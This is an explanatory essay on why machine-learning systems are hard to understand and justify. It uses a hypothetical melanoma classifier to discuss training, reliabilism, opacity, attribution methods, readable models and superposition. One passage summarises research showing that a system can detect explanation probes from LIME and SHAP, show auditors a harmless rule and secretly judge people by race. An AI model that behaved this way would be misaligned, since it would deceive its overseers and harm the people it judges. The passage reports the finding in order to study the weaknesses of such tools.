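# Opacity, Uncertainty and Emergence: Why Machine Learning Is Hard to Understand and to Justify

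## How learned systems differ from programmed ones

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from examples rather than from instructions that a person wrote. The resulting programs, called learned systems, now analyse medical images, predict the shapes of proteins, write code and answer questions in chat. Many work very well, but knowing when to believe their outputs is harder, for three reasons. People cannot follow the internal processing (opacity). The outputs are statistical, so each has some chance of error (uncertainty). The behaviour arises from a huge number of interacting parts that nobody designed individually (emergence). All three bear on a question in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) asks whether people are justified in basing their beliefs on the outputs of AI systems.

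Dermatologists teach a checklist for moles: asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven colour, and a diameter above six millimetres. A programmer could turn it into a program that gives one point for each feature and recommends a referral at three points. Anyone who doubts a referral can check which features scored points. Anyone who dislikes the threshold can lower it to two, knowing in advance that this will affect only patients who score exactly two. The programmer also has to learn what matters about moles before writing the program. In *The Disappointing Power of Statistics*, a supervisor of data science dissertations writes that most of the learning happens in that step, and regrets that data-driven methods made it optional.

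Engineers can sometimes prove that a conventional program will never do some forbidden thing, because they can describe mathematically what each instruction does to the state of the machine. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds no comparable basis for proofs about neural networks, the most common kind of learned system today. A network computes a mathematical function, but nobody has a model of its behaviour that would support general proofs of safety or security. A proof also needs an exact specification of what the system should do, and often there isn't one. For example, a system learns to recognise melanoma from examples largely because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show it.

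This contrast can be exaggerated. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) points out that they seldom prove anything and mostly work until the result is good enough. She cites the faulty configuration file that the security firm CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. That flaw was at least in a particular file, and finding it took only hours. Shaw considers AI new in that its results rest on statistical prediction and are, in a phrase she takes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, "probably approximately correct". Testing therefore differs too, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). A test of ordinary software checks the program against its specification, whereas a test of a learned system adds to the evidence that it behaves acceptably on the inputs it is likely to receive.

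### Training in outline

Training begins with example data. For a skin classifier, these are photographs of lesions, each labelled with the correct diagnosis. The computer represents each photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, becomes a list of 268,203 numbers. The network's first layer multiplies these numbers by its parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed operation such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own parameters. The last layer produces one number between 0 and 1. Such a network has millions of parameters, often tens of millions. If they start at random values, the network's first outputs are useless for diagnosis.

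The next ingredient is a loss, a formula that turns each error into a number. A common choice for yes-or-no questions works as follows, with *p* for the network's output and ln for the natural logarithm:

- if the lesion is a melanoma, loss = −ln(*p*)
- if it is not, loss = −ln(1 − *p*)

An output of 0.92 for a real melanoma costs 0.08. The same output for a harmless mole costs 2.53, about thirty times as much.

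Then come the adjustments. For every parameter the computer works out how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and moves the parameter a small step the other way:

new value = old value − (step size × slope of the loss)

Suppose raising one parameter by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.0002. The slope is 0.2, so with a step size of 0.01 the computer lowers the parameter by 0.002. It adjusts all the parameters at once in this way, using a small batch of photographs, then repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. This is called gradient descent.

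People choose the data, the labels, the layout of the network, the loss and the step size, but the training procedure sets the parameters. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* points out that there are too many parameters for anyone to monitor their adjustment directly, and that it is hard to tell which patterns the finished model uses by inspecting it. Researchers study why the procedure finds values that also work on new photographs.

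A program can learn from data and still be readable. Linear regression, a statistical method far older than neural networks, fits its parameters to examples. It might estimate risk as a constant plus one number times the mole's diameter plus another times the patient's age. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) contrasts deep networks, which have many layers, with this kind of model: each variable in the regression stands for something in the world, and a reader can see from the equation how the variables are related. Nothing indicates what each parameter in a deep network stands for.

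A network with millions of parameters can fit its training photographs closely and still fail on new patients, so developers hold some examples back. *A Real-Time Mobile AI-Assisted System for Skin Disease Prescreening*, a feasibility study of a smartphone app, used a typical split of its 38,459 images, with 30,819 for training, 3,820 for validation and 3,820 for testing. Developers generally use the validation set to compare versions of a network and decide when to stop training. Melanomas made up about 15% of each set.

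The error rate on the test set is a reliable estimate only if the test images had no influence on the parameters. Scorzato (2024) explains how easily researchers break this condition without cheating. They read a paper that reports which network design did best on a public collection of images, adopt that design, and test their own network on the same collection. Strictly speaking, those images have already influenced their network. Scorzato adds that successful applications are published far more often than failures, which makes the field look more successful than it is.

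### "Melanoma, 0.92"

In a hypothetical example used throughout, a doctor photographs a dark patch on a patient's back and gives the picture to a classifier, which returns "melanoma, 0.92". The doctor must decide whether to cut the patch out.

The example is close to actual practice. In *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) studied Moleanalyzer pro, a commercial product that scores each lesion from 0 to 1 and classifies anything above 0.5 as malignant. Its training data were 129,487 images from a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that shows structures beneath the surface of the skin. The researchers took 350 lesions from the files of the Heidelberg university clinic, none of them in the training data, and gave the network a dermatoscope image and an ordinary close-up of each. Of the 106 melanomas, the network missed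 8 when given the dermatoscope images and 38 when given the close-ups.

So the doctor would first want to know what kind of picture the classifier was trained on, and whether the new picture is of that kind. The cut-off also matters. When Vollmer and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to 0.31 for the close-ups, the share of malignant lesions that the network detected rose from 60.5% to 69.7%, and the share of harmless ones it correctly classified as harmless fell from 79.4% to 74.8%. A doctor might also ask how the right answers were decided. In Heidelberg, about nine diagnoses in ten came from laboratory examination of tissue, and the rest from expert agreement with at least two years of follow-up.

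In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 studies that had followed patients through real clinics. On average, AI caught 80.9% of melanomas and dermatologists caught 78.6%, and each correctly cleared about three quarters of the other lesions. Individual AI systems varied widely, catching between 16.4% and 100% of melanomas. Nine of the studies included only lesions that were pigmented or already looked suspicious.

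That selection matters because it changes how often the same classifier's flags are correct. In the pooled figures, AI caught 80.9% of melanomas and cleared 75.6% of other lesions. At those rates, if half of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, the system flags about 405 melanomas and 122 other lesions, so roughly three in four flags are correct. If only 100 of the 1,000 are melanomas, it flags about 81 of them and 220 other lesions, so about one in four flags is correct. A score of 0.92 is stronger evidence than a flag alone, but how strong it is also depends on the mix of patients.

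### Reasons and track records

Suppose the doctor believes the output and the patch is indeed a melanoma. The belief is true, but it may not be justified, meaning reasonable to hold. A doctor who diagnosed by tossing a coin would sometimes be right, but would not be justified in believing the result. Philosophers disagree about what this doctor lacks.

Internalists hold that beliefs are justified by reasons, and that justification depends only on what is internal to the thinker. Many of them take "internal" to mean what the thinker can find by reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* also describes a broader version that counts a person's whole mental life as internal. A dermatologist who can point to a ragged border and a blue-grey patch has reasons of the required kind.

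Reliabilists fault the coin because it is a bad method. In Alvin Goldman's classic 1979 version of their view, a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that most of the beliefs it produces are true. He left vague how large that majority must be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), it need not be 100% but should presumably be well above half. The believer does not have to know how the process works, so people were justified in believing their eyes long before anyone understood optics.

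Some philosophers argue that a person can know things without being able to give reasons for them. Their favourite example is chicken-sexers, who reliably sort male chicks from female ones but cannot say how. Their opponents favour the case of Norman, which Laurence BonJour invented in 1980. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was plainly unjustified, however reliable its source.

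The doctor who receives the score of 0.92 is in a better position than Norman because she can look up a trial of the machine. Its published track record is a reason she can state, even if she cannot say what in the photograph produced the score. An internalist therefore need not tell her to ignore the machine. If a colleague had read nothing and just happened to own a reliable device, a simple reliabilist would call the colleague's belief justified, but an internalist would want to know what grounds the colleague has.

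*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* suggests that people in general are already reliabilists about machine learning without having thought about it, which would explain why they adopted it so widely while its workings stayed hidden. Some successes support this attitude. For example, AlphaFold 2, a learned system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and a high fraction of its predictions have proved very accurate. Beisbart thinks this record justifies people in expecting the next prediction to be true or nearly so. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, has developed the idea into a theory for algorithms called computational reliabilism. For the skin classifier, it is hard to say whether the record with 8 missed melanomas or the one with 38 should count.

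### Three questions about one output

An engineer could print every parameter and intermediate sum behind the classifier's score of 0.92 for this photograph, but the printout would contain millions of numbers, none of them labelled "border" or "colour". A process is opaque in this sense when the person who has to judge its result does not know the elements of the process that matter for judging it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* argues that in high-stakes settings such as diagnosis, someone who cannot explain why a model prompted one decision and not another has reasonable grounds to doubt that the decision is justified. In this case, the score may reflect something at the edge of the photograph instead of the lesion.

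The doctor's number looks like a probability, and the last step of the computation forces it to lie between 0 and 1, but that step doesn't guarantee that 92 of every 100 lesions with this score are melanomas. Even if that held on the test set, it might not hold in her clinic. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, starts from the experience that models which are impressively accurate under training conditions fail in unexpected ways once in use. Some early melanomas and some harmless moles may look alike in any photograph, and more photographs of the same kind would not separate them. Other errors come from having too little data, for instance on rare tumours, and more examples would help.

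Learned systems can also behave in ways nobody planned. Vollmer and colleagues cropped their close-ups partly to remove skin markings, which doctors sometimes draw around a lesion that worries them. If marked lesions were more often malignant in the training data, the system could learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer, although no one wrote a rule about ink. This is emergence on a small scale. Unplanned behaviour can be far more varied in a large language model, which learns to predict text and can then converse, write programs and operate other software, than in a classifier that returns a single number. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes both the performance and the risks of AI systems as emergent properties of their data and the scale of their training.

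No founding text seems to have introduced opacity, uncertainty and emergence as a set. They are best taken as a way of grouping three literatures that developed separately. Philosophers of science were writing about opacity in computer simulations before deep learning became common, statisticians have measured uncertainty for far longer, and the idea of emergence comes from philosophy and the study of complex systems. Related groupings exist. *AI Assurance* mentions probabilistic outputs and emergent failures together when explaining why the usual software testing methods do not carry over to AI. According to the summary in Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper What Are The Practical Implications*, the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI named opaqueness, complexity, unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour as obstacles to enforcing the law.

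The closest older list is in *The Ethics of Algorithms* (2016), where Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues sorted the ethical concerns about algorithms into six kinds, three of them epistemic. Evidence is inconclusive when it rests on statistical correlation and so yields only probable conclusions. It is inscrutable when people cannot examine the connection between the data and the conclusion. It is misguided when the data are poor, since a conclusion can be no better than the data behind it. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* still uses these three headings.

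Inconclusive evidence corresponds to uncertainty, and inscrutable evidence to opacity. Misguided evidence has no heading of its own in the newer grouping, which is a loss, because wrong labels in the training data can make the 0.92 unreliable however carefully anyone measures the uncertainty. Emergence has no counterpart in the 2016 list, whose three epistemic concerns are all about the quality of the evidence for a conclusion that an algorithm has already produced. Emergence also covers behaviour that nobody thought to examine. This matters most to safety engineers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes their traditional method, which requires them to show that a system behaves as specified and that they have analysed all its hazards. When a system can acquire behaviour that no one planned, they cannot easily tell whether their list of hazards is complete.

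## What is hidden in an opaque system, and from whom

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process opaque to a person at a particular time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, meaning those that matter for judging its result. He called a process essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. This idea of opacity comes from work on computer simulations, such as those that project the climate.

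The doctor with the score of 0.92 may not know that the classifier learned from dermatoscope images. She can look up this relevant fact, which will make the process slightly less opaque to her. But she cannot work through all the arithmetic. If the network performs five billion multiplications per photograph, a realistic number for an image of 299 by 299 pixels, she would need about 475 years to repeat them at one per second, eight hours a day. The process is therefore essentially opaque to her and to everyone else, provided that the individual multiplications are relevant elements of it.

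Humphreys did not settle which elements of a process are relevant to justifying its result. One mathematician, he noted, may regard a step as part of what justifies a theorem while another finds it too trivial to count. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) argues that this leads to a dilemma. If the elements are large, such as "the network turned the photograph into a score", there are few of them and anyone can know them. If they are as small as single multiplications, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters, since learning the result of one multiplication would not help a doctor judge the lesion.

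*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) offered a more precise version, in which a process is opaque to someone who lacks access to all the steps of the justification and cannot survey them. The idea of surveying comes from a dispute about the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough for any flat map. Its proof used a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko pointed out that no mathematician could check them all by hand. This version avoids the dilemma because nobody can check the whole computation by hand, however they divide it up.

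It suits simulations better than classifiers, though. A climate simulation starts from equations for air and water, and if every step is correct, the result follows from those equations. Someone who examined all the classifier's steps would learn that these parameters turn this photograph into 0.92, but not whether the patch is a melanoma, because no step is a claim about melanoma that a dermatologist could accept or reject.

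### Knowing every step

Beisbart mainly objects that both definitions are too narrow. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. She may still not see that a variable rose above 1 because of the values that three variables had one step earlier, or know what would have happened if one of those values had been different. With the skin classifier, Susan could list every product that went into the 0.92 and still not know whether a smoother border would have lowered it.

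Beisbart concludes that opacity is a matter of degree. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have just set it up find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. For him, understanding includes being able to work out how the outcome would change if the conditions changed slightly. A British climate model, for example, projected a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100, and it is extremely hard to infer what the figure would be if the model treated clouds differently. By this measure, the dermatologists' mole checklist is hardly opaque.

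Beisbart gives two reasons why scientists can't fully solve this problem by changing the clouds and running the model again. The first is computing time. A low-resolution version of that climate model took about four hours of processor time to simulate one month. This reason does not apply to a skin classifier, which scores a photograph in a fraction of a second. Anyone with image-editing software could smooth the border in a thousand different ways and have all the scores within hours, and some methods for explaining networks work much like this. The second reason applies better to the classifier. People mostly learn rough tendencies from repeated runs, and a doctor who knows that smoother borders usually lower the score still does not know how much this border contributed to this score of 0.92.

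### Secrecy, skill and scale

A definition that refers to average scientists is useful for comparing methods, but it leaves out the doctor and the patient. They are closer to the people Jenna Burrell had in mind in *How the machine thinks* (2016), which covers systems such as credit scoring, fraud detection and spam filters. Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: companies and states keep systems secret, most people lack the technical skill to read them, and the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms prevent even skilled readers from understanding them.

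A patient can run into all three. The manufacturer may treat the classifier's parameters as a trade secret. Even if it published them, neither the patient nor her doctor could read them. An engineer could, but would find a calculation over thousands of dimensions that doesn't resemble the way people reason about moles. A disclosure law would deal with the secrecy and an expert adviser with the lack of skill, but the engineer's difficulty would remain. That difficulty is a poor reason for keeping the parameters secret, because outsiders who have them can test the system as often as they like, even if nobody can interpret them.

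Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge of the system. Opacity is "shallow" when the people affected do not know how a system reached its output but the institution using it could find out. In the standard "black box" case, the experts do not know either. Opacity is "deep" when the experts could not possibly know what the system might do. Müller's concern is privacy. A patient who lets a clinic store her photograph would want to know what an analysis might reveal about her, but the clinic cannot tell her because a later analysis may find patterns that nobody was looking for. Müller argues that people cannot give informed consent under such conditions.

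Müller also thinks people object to opacity because they want decisions to be justified to them. Someone who asks why her bank refused her a loan wants reasons that could justify the refusal, and a causal history of the decision would not satisfy her. If that is right, a complete printout of the network's arithmetic would be the wrong kind of answer, even if she had the 475 years needed to read it.

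Philosophers disagree about whether opacity belongs to the system or to the people studying it. According to Facchini and Termine, most researchers on explainable AI implicitly treat it as a property of the system, a by-product of its complexity. Humphreys's definition ties it to what a particular person knows, but Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that a person's limitations do not explain every instance. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes the opacity of simulations to developers who neglect good software engineering. That is plausible for large climate models, in which programmers join many sub-models with local patches that have no theoretical motive. It is less so for a trained network, because programmers did not write its parameters and cannot rewrite them more clearly.

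### What full access reveals

If the manufacturer handed over the code, the parameters and a full record of the computation that produced the 0.92, what an expert would gain would depend on which kind of transparency she wanted. Creel distinguishes three kinds in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that lead from input to output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel argues that each can be present without the others.

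An expert who has the code can see how the layers work, because a network repeats a few simple operations. She may still miss errors in ready-made software that the code relies on. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey found coding errors only when they computed the same quantity with two standard packages and compared the results.

She could learn from the record of the run whether the doctor's camera compressed the photograph before the network received it. The record could also reveal hardware faults that nobody could find by reading the program, such as the damage cosmic rays do to data stored on balloon-borne telescopes. Under this heading, Creel also includes knowledge of how people collected the data. Her example is the software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It often draws on arrest records, which are racially skewed, and the code doesn't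 show this. A manufacturer that released its code and parameters but kept its training photographs would withhold the same kind of information.

The algorithm is a harder case because a learned system has two. The expert can read the training procedure, which people wrote, but the trained network follows a second algorithm that nobody wrote. Creel grants that, at least in smaller networks, someone with the parameters could trace every artificial neuron's response to a new image and predict the classification. That person would still not know why the network classified the image as it did, or how much each neuron contributed. The expert therefore lacks functional transparency even though nobody has withheld anything from her.

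In 2022 the philosopher Florian Boge made a related distinction between how a network learns and what it has learned. The "how" is the way training changes the network in response to data, which Boge sees as continuous with the complexity that makes simulations opaque. The "what" is the set of features in the data that the network came to rely on. He thinks this has no counterpart in simulations, whose builders must describe their target before writing any code.

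His main illustration is a test from particle physics. Physicists usually give their software informative quantities calculated from the raw measurements, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. Deep networks given only the raw measurements beat the older methods, and adding the calculated quantities improved them only modestly, so they had evidently extracted most of that information already. The physicists could recognise this because they knew which quantities mattered, whereas dermatologists have no complete list of what a photograph of skin might contain.

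Progress on one of Boge's questions does not necessarily help with the other. Someone could prove that gradient descent finds good parameters for a wide class of networks and still not know whether this classifier responds to ink. Discovering that it does respond to ink would not explain how training caused it to do so.

| What was hidden | After full access to the code, the parameters and a record of the run |
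|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Visible, apart from any training data that the manufacturer keeps |
| The meaning of the code to people without technical skill | Still hidden from the doctor and patient, though an expert can help |
| How the code carries out the algorithm | Mostly visible, apart from errors in ready-made software |
| What happened to this photograph | Visible |
| How training arrived at these parameters | The procedure is visible, but the reasons for the values are not |
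| What the network learned to respond to | Still hidden |

### Features without names

Someone can have every number in a network and still be unable to tell what it learned. In later work, Humphreys called this problem "representational opacity", a notion that Ratti (2026) reconstructs in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. In most scientific models, such as linear regression, the representation is local, meaning that each variable stands for one thing. In a deep network, the representation is distributed, so many neurons help represent each feature and each neuron helps represent many features.

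A two-neuron example shows the difficulty. Suppose a network registers how dark a lesion is and how ragged its border is, but neuron A holds darkness plus raggedness and neuron B holds darkness minus raggedness. A lesion with darkness 3 and raggedness 1 gives A = 4 and B = 2. Neither neuron represents darkness alone, and A would also be 4 for a pale lesion with darkness 1 and raggedness 3. Anyone who knows the two formulas can recover the darkness, (A + B)/2 = 3, and the raggedness, (A − B)/2 = 1. In a real network, nobody supplies the formulas, thousands of neurons are involved, and the functions that connect the layers are not simple sums.

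Even a perfect unmixing might produce something that no dermatologist recognises. Ratti contrasts two ways of preparing brain scans for a learned system in psychiatry. In the older way, psychiatrists choose measurements that mean something in their field, such as cortical thickness, and their colleagues can dispute the choice. In the newer way, the network slides a small grid of parameters across the image, computes a weighted sum at each position and passes the resulting map to the next layer. Training sets the grid's values, so nobody decides what the map should pick out. Some maps respond to edges or colours. Others may correspond to nothing that people have a word for, and in 2017 Alvarado and Humphreys asked whether some of these will always be unknowable. Interpretability research has begun to recover some of a network's features, but not all.

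Humphreys wrote in 2008 that computational methods push humans away from the centre of the search for knowledge, and he later came to think that learned systems push them further. Ratti tests this by asking how much "epistemic control" scientists keep, which depends on how far two conditions are met. What a tool does must be responsive to the field's standards (tracking), and someone in the field must be able to follow how it reached its result (tracing). The routine laboratory method for copying DNA meets both conditions. A network that sorts cancer images by stray marks on them fails the tracking condition.

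Ratti thinks Humphreys overstated the loss. Biologists who want to know a cancer's mechanism, meaning which molecules act on which, cannot get it from a large network, but those who only want to sort tumours into molecular types can check the network's groups against clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti adds that people still decide what counts as representative data and whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm.

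Such decisions matter, as was clear when researchers lowered the Heidelberg classifier's cut-off. But they control how a system behaves on average, while the doctor has to assess a single photograph. Ratti also sees a drawback in tools that can only classify, because they draw researchers towards questions that classification can answer. If biologists stop looking for mechanisms because their best tools cannot identify them, it is less reassuring that opacity does little harm to their remaining goals.

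### Is opacity really the obstacle?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan denies that opacity is the main thing that stops scientists from understanding the world through learned systems. She distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the thing it models, and begins with the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. Schelling laid out two kinds of coins and moved a coin to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. After several rounds the board was segregated, even though the rule allowed coins to stay in a local minority.

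The model shows how mild individual preferences could segregate a city without institutional racism, but not whether any city became segregated this way. Showing that required evidence about why real people move house, which came only years later and was limited. Sullivan points out that nobody needs to follow a particular coin around the board, or know which programming language a later version used, to learn either of these things. The obstacle at first was a lack of evidence connecting the model to real cities, which she calls "link uncertainty".

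She accepts that opacity would block understanding if people knew only a system's inputs and outputs. But she argues that people know more than this about deep networks, since the builders know how they trained and tested them and can roughly map the image regions that influenced an output. She then compares three networks she regards as equally opaque.

One example is a melanoma classifier from 2017. Dermatologists know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link between the model and the disease is strong, and the network can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Its developers trained it mainly on white skin, which Sullivan thinks limits the understanding to that population but does not eliminate it.

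Deep Patient, trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people, predicts 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that doctors test for diabetes so routinely that the frequency of testing carried no information. That suggests the network partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan concludes that Deep Patient shows records can predict disease and gives researchers hypotheses to test, but does not yet explain why anyone falls ill.

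The link is weakest for a network that guessed sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures each of one gay and one straight person, it told them apart 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both orientation and the face. But the network also responded to grooming and to the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones, and other research counted against the theory.

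The three networks are equally opaque but provide very different amounts of understanding, so Sullivan is right to infer that something other than opacity accounts for the difference. But her comparison holds opacity fixed, so it cannot show that opacity does no harm. To show that, she would need to compare networks with equally good links and different degrees of opacity.

Dermatologists know that ragged borders are a sign of melanoma, but this does not establish that the network relies on them. It might rely on ink in the images instead. Sullivan uses maps of influential image regions to rule such things out, so scientists must remove some of the opacity before the link is secure. Boge thinks her account does not go far enough. In his view, a network can succeed by using features that nobody has identified, and scientists then lack the concepts to explain its success.

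Sullivan anticipates a different worry, that the explanation comes entirely from the outside evidence rather than from the model. She replies that the model still helps to explain once the link is secure. She adds that even if the model were only a temporary tool, looking inside it would not improve anyone's understanding of the disease.

Sullivan has since given opacity a larger role. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* (2022), she argues that when more is at stake in accepting a false conclusion, scientists need stronger evidence from outside the model and more transparency about its inferences. A network that diagnoses cancer would then have to meet a higher standard on both counts than one that sorts holiday photographs.

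Opacity also matters less when an independent test follows. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) uses the old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they establish whether it is right. An opaque network can be harmless in discovery if justification does not depend on it. In a skin clinic, high scores are followed by such a test, because the doctor cuts the patch out and a laboratory examines the tissue. After a score of 0.08, she may well send the patient home without removing the patch, and then no laboratory checks the network's answer.

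## What explanation methods can and cannot reveal

After the doctor cuts out the patch, a laboratory can determine whether it was a melanoma, but not what in the photograph raised the score to 0.92. Engineers have built many tools to investigate what raised the score. Some compare the network's outputs for different inputs without looking inside it. Others examine the numbers inside the network and sort them into parts that people can name. Language models can also produce explanations in words, but nothing guarantees that the words describe the computation.

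### Dividing up a score

Feature attribution divides the credit for one output among the parts of the input. SHAP, a popular method from 2017, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features of the photograph as the players and the rise in the score as the winnings.

Suppose a very simple classifier responds to only two features and gives these scores:

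| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Ragged border only | 0.30 |
| Uneven colour only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.92 |

What the border adds depends on what is already there. On its own, a ragged border raises the score by 0.20, from 0.10 to 0.30. If the colour is already uneven, it raises the score by 0.52, from 0.40 to 0.92. The Shapley value is the average over the two possible orders:

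- ragged border: (0.20 + 0.52) / 2 = 0.36
- uneven colour: (0.30 + 0.62) / 2 = 0.46

The two values add up to 0.82, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.92. But if the border were smooth, the score would fall by 0.52, not by the 0.36 that a doctor may expect after reading "0.36 for the border". The two features together add 0.32 more than they do separately, and Shapley's rule splits this surplus equally between them. Attribution therefore divides credit fairly, but it does not show how the output would change if the patient's mole were different.

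Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, so twenty features have 1,048,576. The software usually scores a sample of these and estimates the rest. For photographs, it often treats patches of neighbouring pixels as the features.

A more basic difficulty is that a feature can be made "absent" in different ways. Every photograph has some colour, so the software can remove the uneven colour only by replacing it with something else, such as a uniform brown or a patch from another patient's picture. If a different replacement raises the border-only score from 0.30 to 0.60 and the other scores stay the same, the border's share becomes 0.51 and the colour's 0.31. This reverses their order, although the classifier and the original photograph have not changed.

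Another family of methods marks the photograph itself. The computer calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, using the same calculation as in training but with pixels in place of parameters. It then highlights the pixels where the change would be largest. If the heat map highlights a ruler or an ink mark, the developer knows at once that something has gone wrong. A map that highlights the edge of the lesion is harder to interpret, because the network might be responding to the ragged outline, the colour there or a faint trace of ink.

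### Explanations that miss the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained parameters with random ones, layer by layer, and drew new heat maps. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects its learning should change. Simple gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed and resembled the output of a program that only finds edges. Such maps can look convincing because the edges in a photograph often belong to the object the network is classifying.

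Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a dishonest developer could exploit these tools. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the system's scores for them, and fits a simple model to the results. The altered copies often look unlike any real record, so the researchers built a system that could detect them. It applied a harmless rule to the copies and judged real defendants by race alone. LIME's explanations then showed the harmless rule. The method was less effective against SHAP.

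A milder version of this failure can occur without any dishonesty. A skin classifier that was never trained on photographs with a brown rectangle painted over the lesion may respond to them arbitrarily. An explanation based on those responses will partly describe how the classifier behaves on pictures that no clinic would take.

Different methods also give different answers. Krishna and colleagues compared six of them in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that they often ranked different features highest for the same prediction. Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the two-feature example, 0.36 and 0.52 are correct answers to different questions. But a user who sees only one ranking cannot tell that another method would have reversed it.

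Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, add that many explanations come from a second learned system, so the doctor has to consider the reliability of both systems. They think these tools mainly help engineers catch gross errors. A doctor may get more from knowing how the developers trained the classifier and which patients they do not recommend it for.

### Models simple enough to read

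Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues against explaining opaque models after the fact when the stakes are high, because such an explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases, for example, is wrong about the other 10%, and users cannot tell which those are.

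Rudin would train a readable model from the start. In one of her examples, a computer searched Florida court records and found a set of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that they are about as accurate on those records as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use and that can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information.

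Readable models also make some mistakes easier to find. Theunissen and Browning discuss a system that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals treated asthmatics so intensively that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used these ratings to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that was protecting asthmatics. In a readable model, a doctor can find the line about asthma and delete it, which isn't possible in a deep network because it has no such line.

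Rudin rejects the common claim that readable models are less accurate when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. Photographs are harder because they have no column for features such as a border. Her group has built image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, and these came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks at identifying birds. A user can see which patches the network matched but may not see why, because the network learned its measure of similarity in training.

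Theunissen and Browning also report a reply from the philosopher Alex John London, who says readable models often take far longer to train. London thinks opaque systems are not so different from the rest of medicine, where knowledge of causes is often incomplete. He would put the effort into careful trials, because patients suffer when doctors demand an explanation of a treatment before testing whether it works.

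Where a readable model performs equally well in such trials, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque one. Choosing a readable model may reduce accuracy somewhat on skin photographs. Nobody has yet built a readable model that handles conversation or programming well, so there is no such choice for those tasks.

### More features than neurons

To understand a language model, researchers therefore have to work with the network that training produced. The earlier example mixed only two features across two neurons, so anyone with the formulas could recover both. But language models seem to represent far more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition.

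Two neurons can hold three features if each feature has its own pattern:

| Feature of the text | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| In French | 1 | 0 |
| About chess | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| About tax | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A feature's reading is calculated by multiplying each of the two neurons' values by the feature's entry for that neuron and adding the products, with a negative result counted as zero. An English text about tax gives the neurons the values −0.5 and −0.87. The reading for tax is then 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1, and the readings for French and chess are negative, so they count as zero. A French text about chess gives the values 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings for French and chess are each 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, their patterns cancel out and all three readings are zero.

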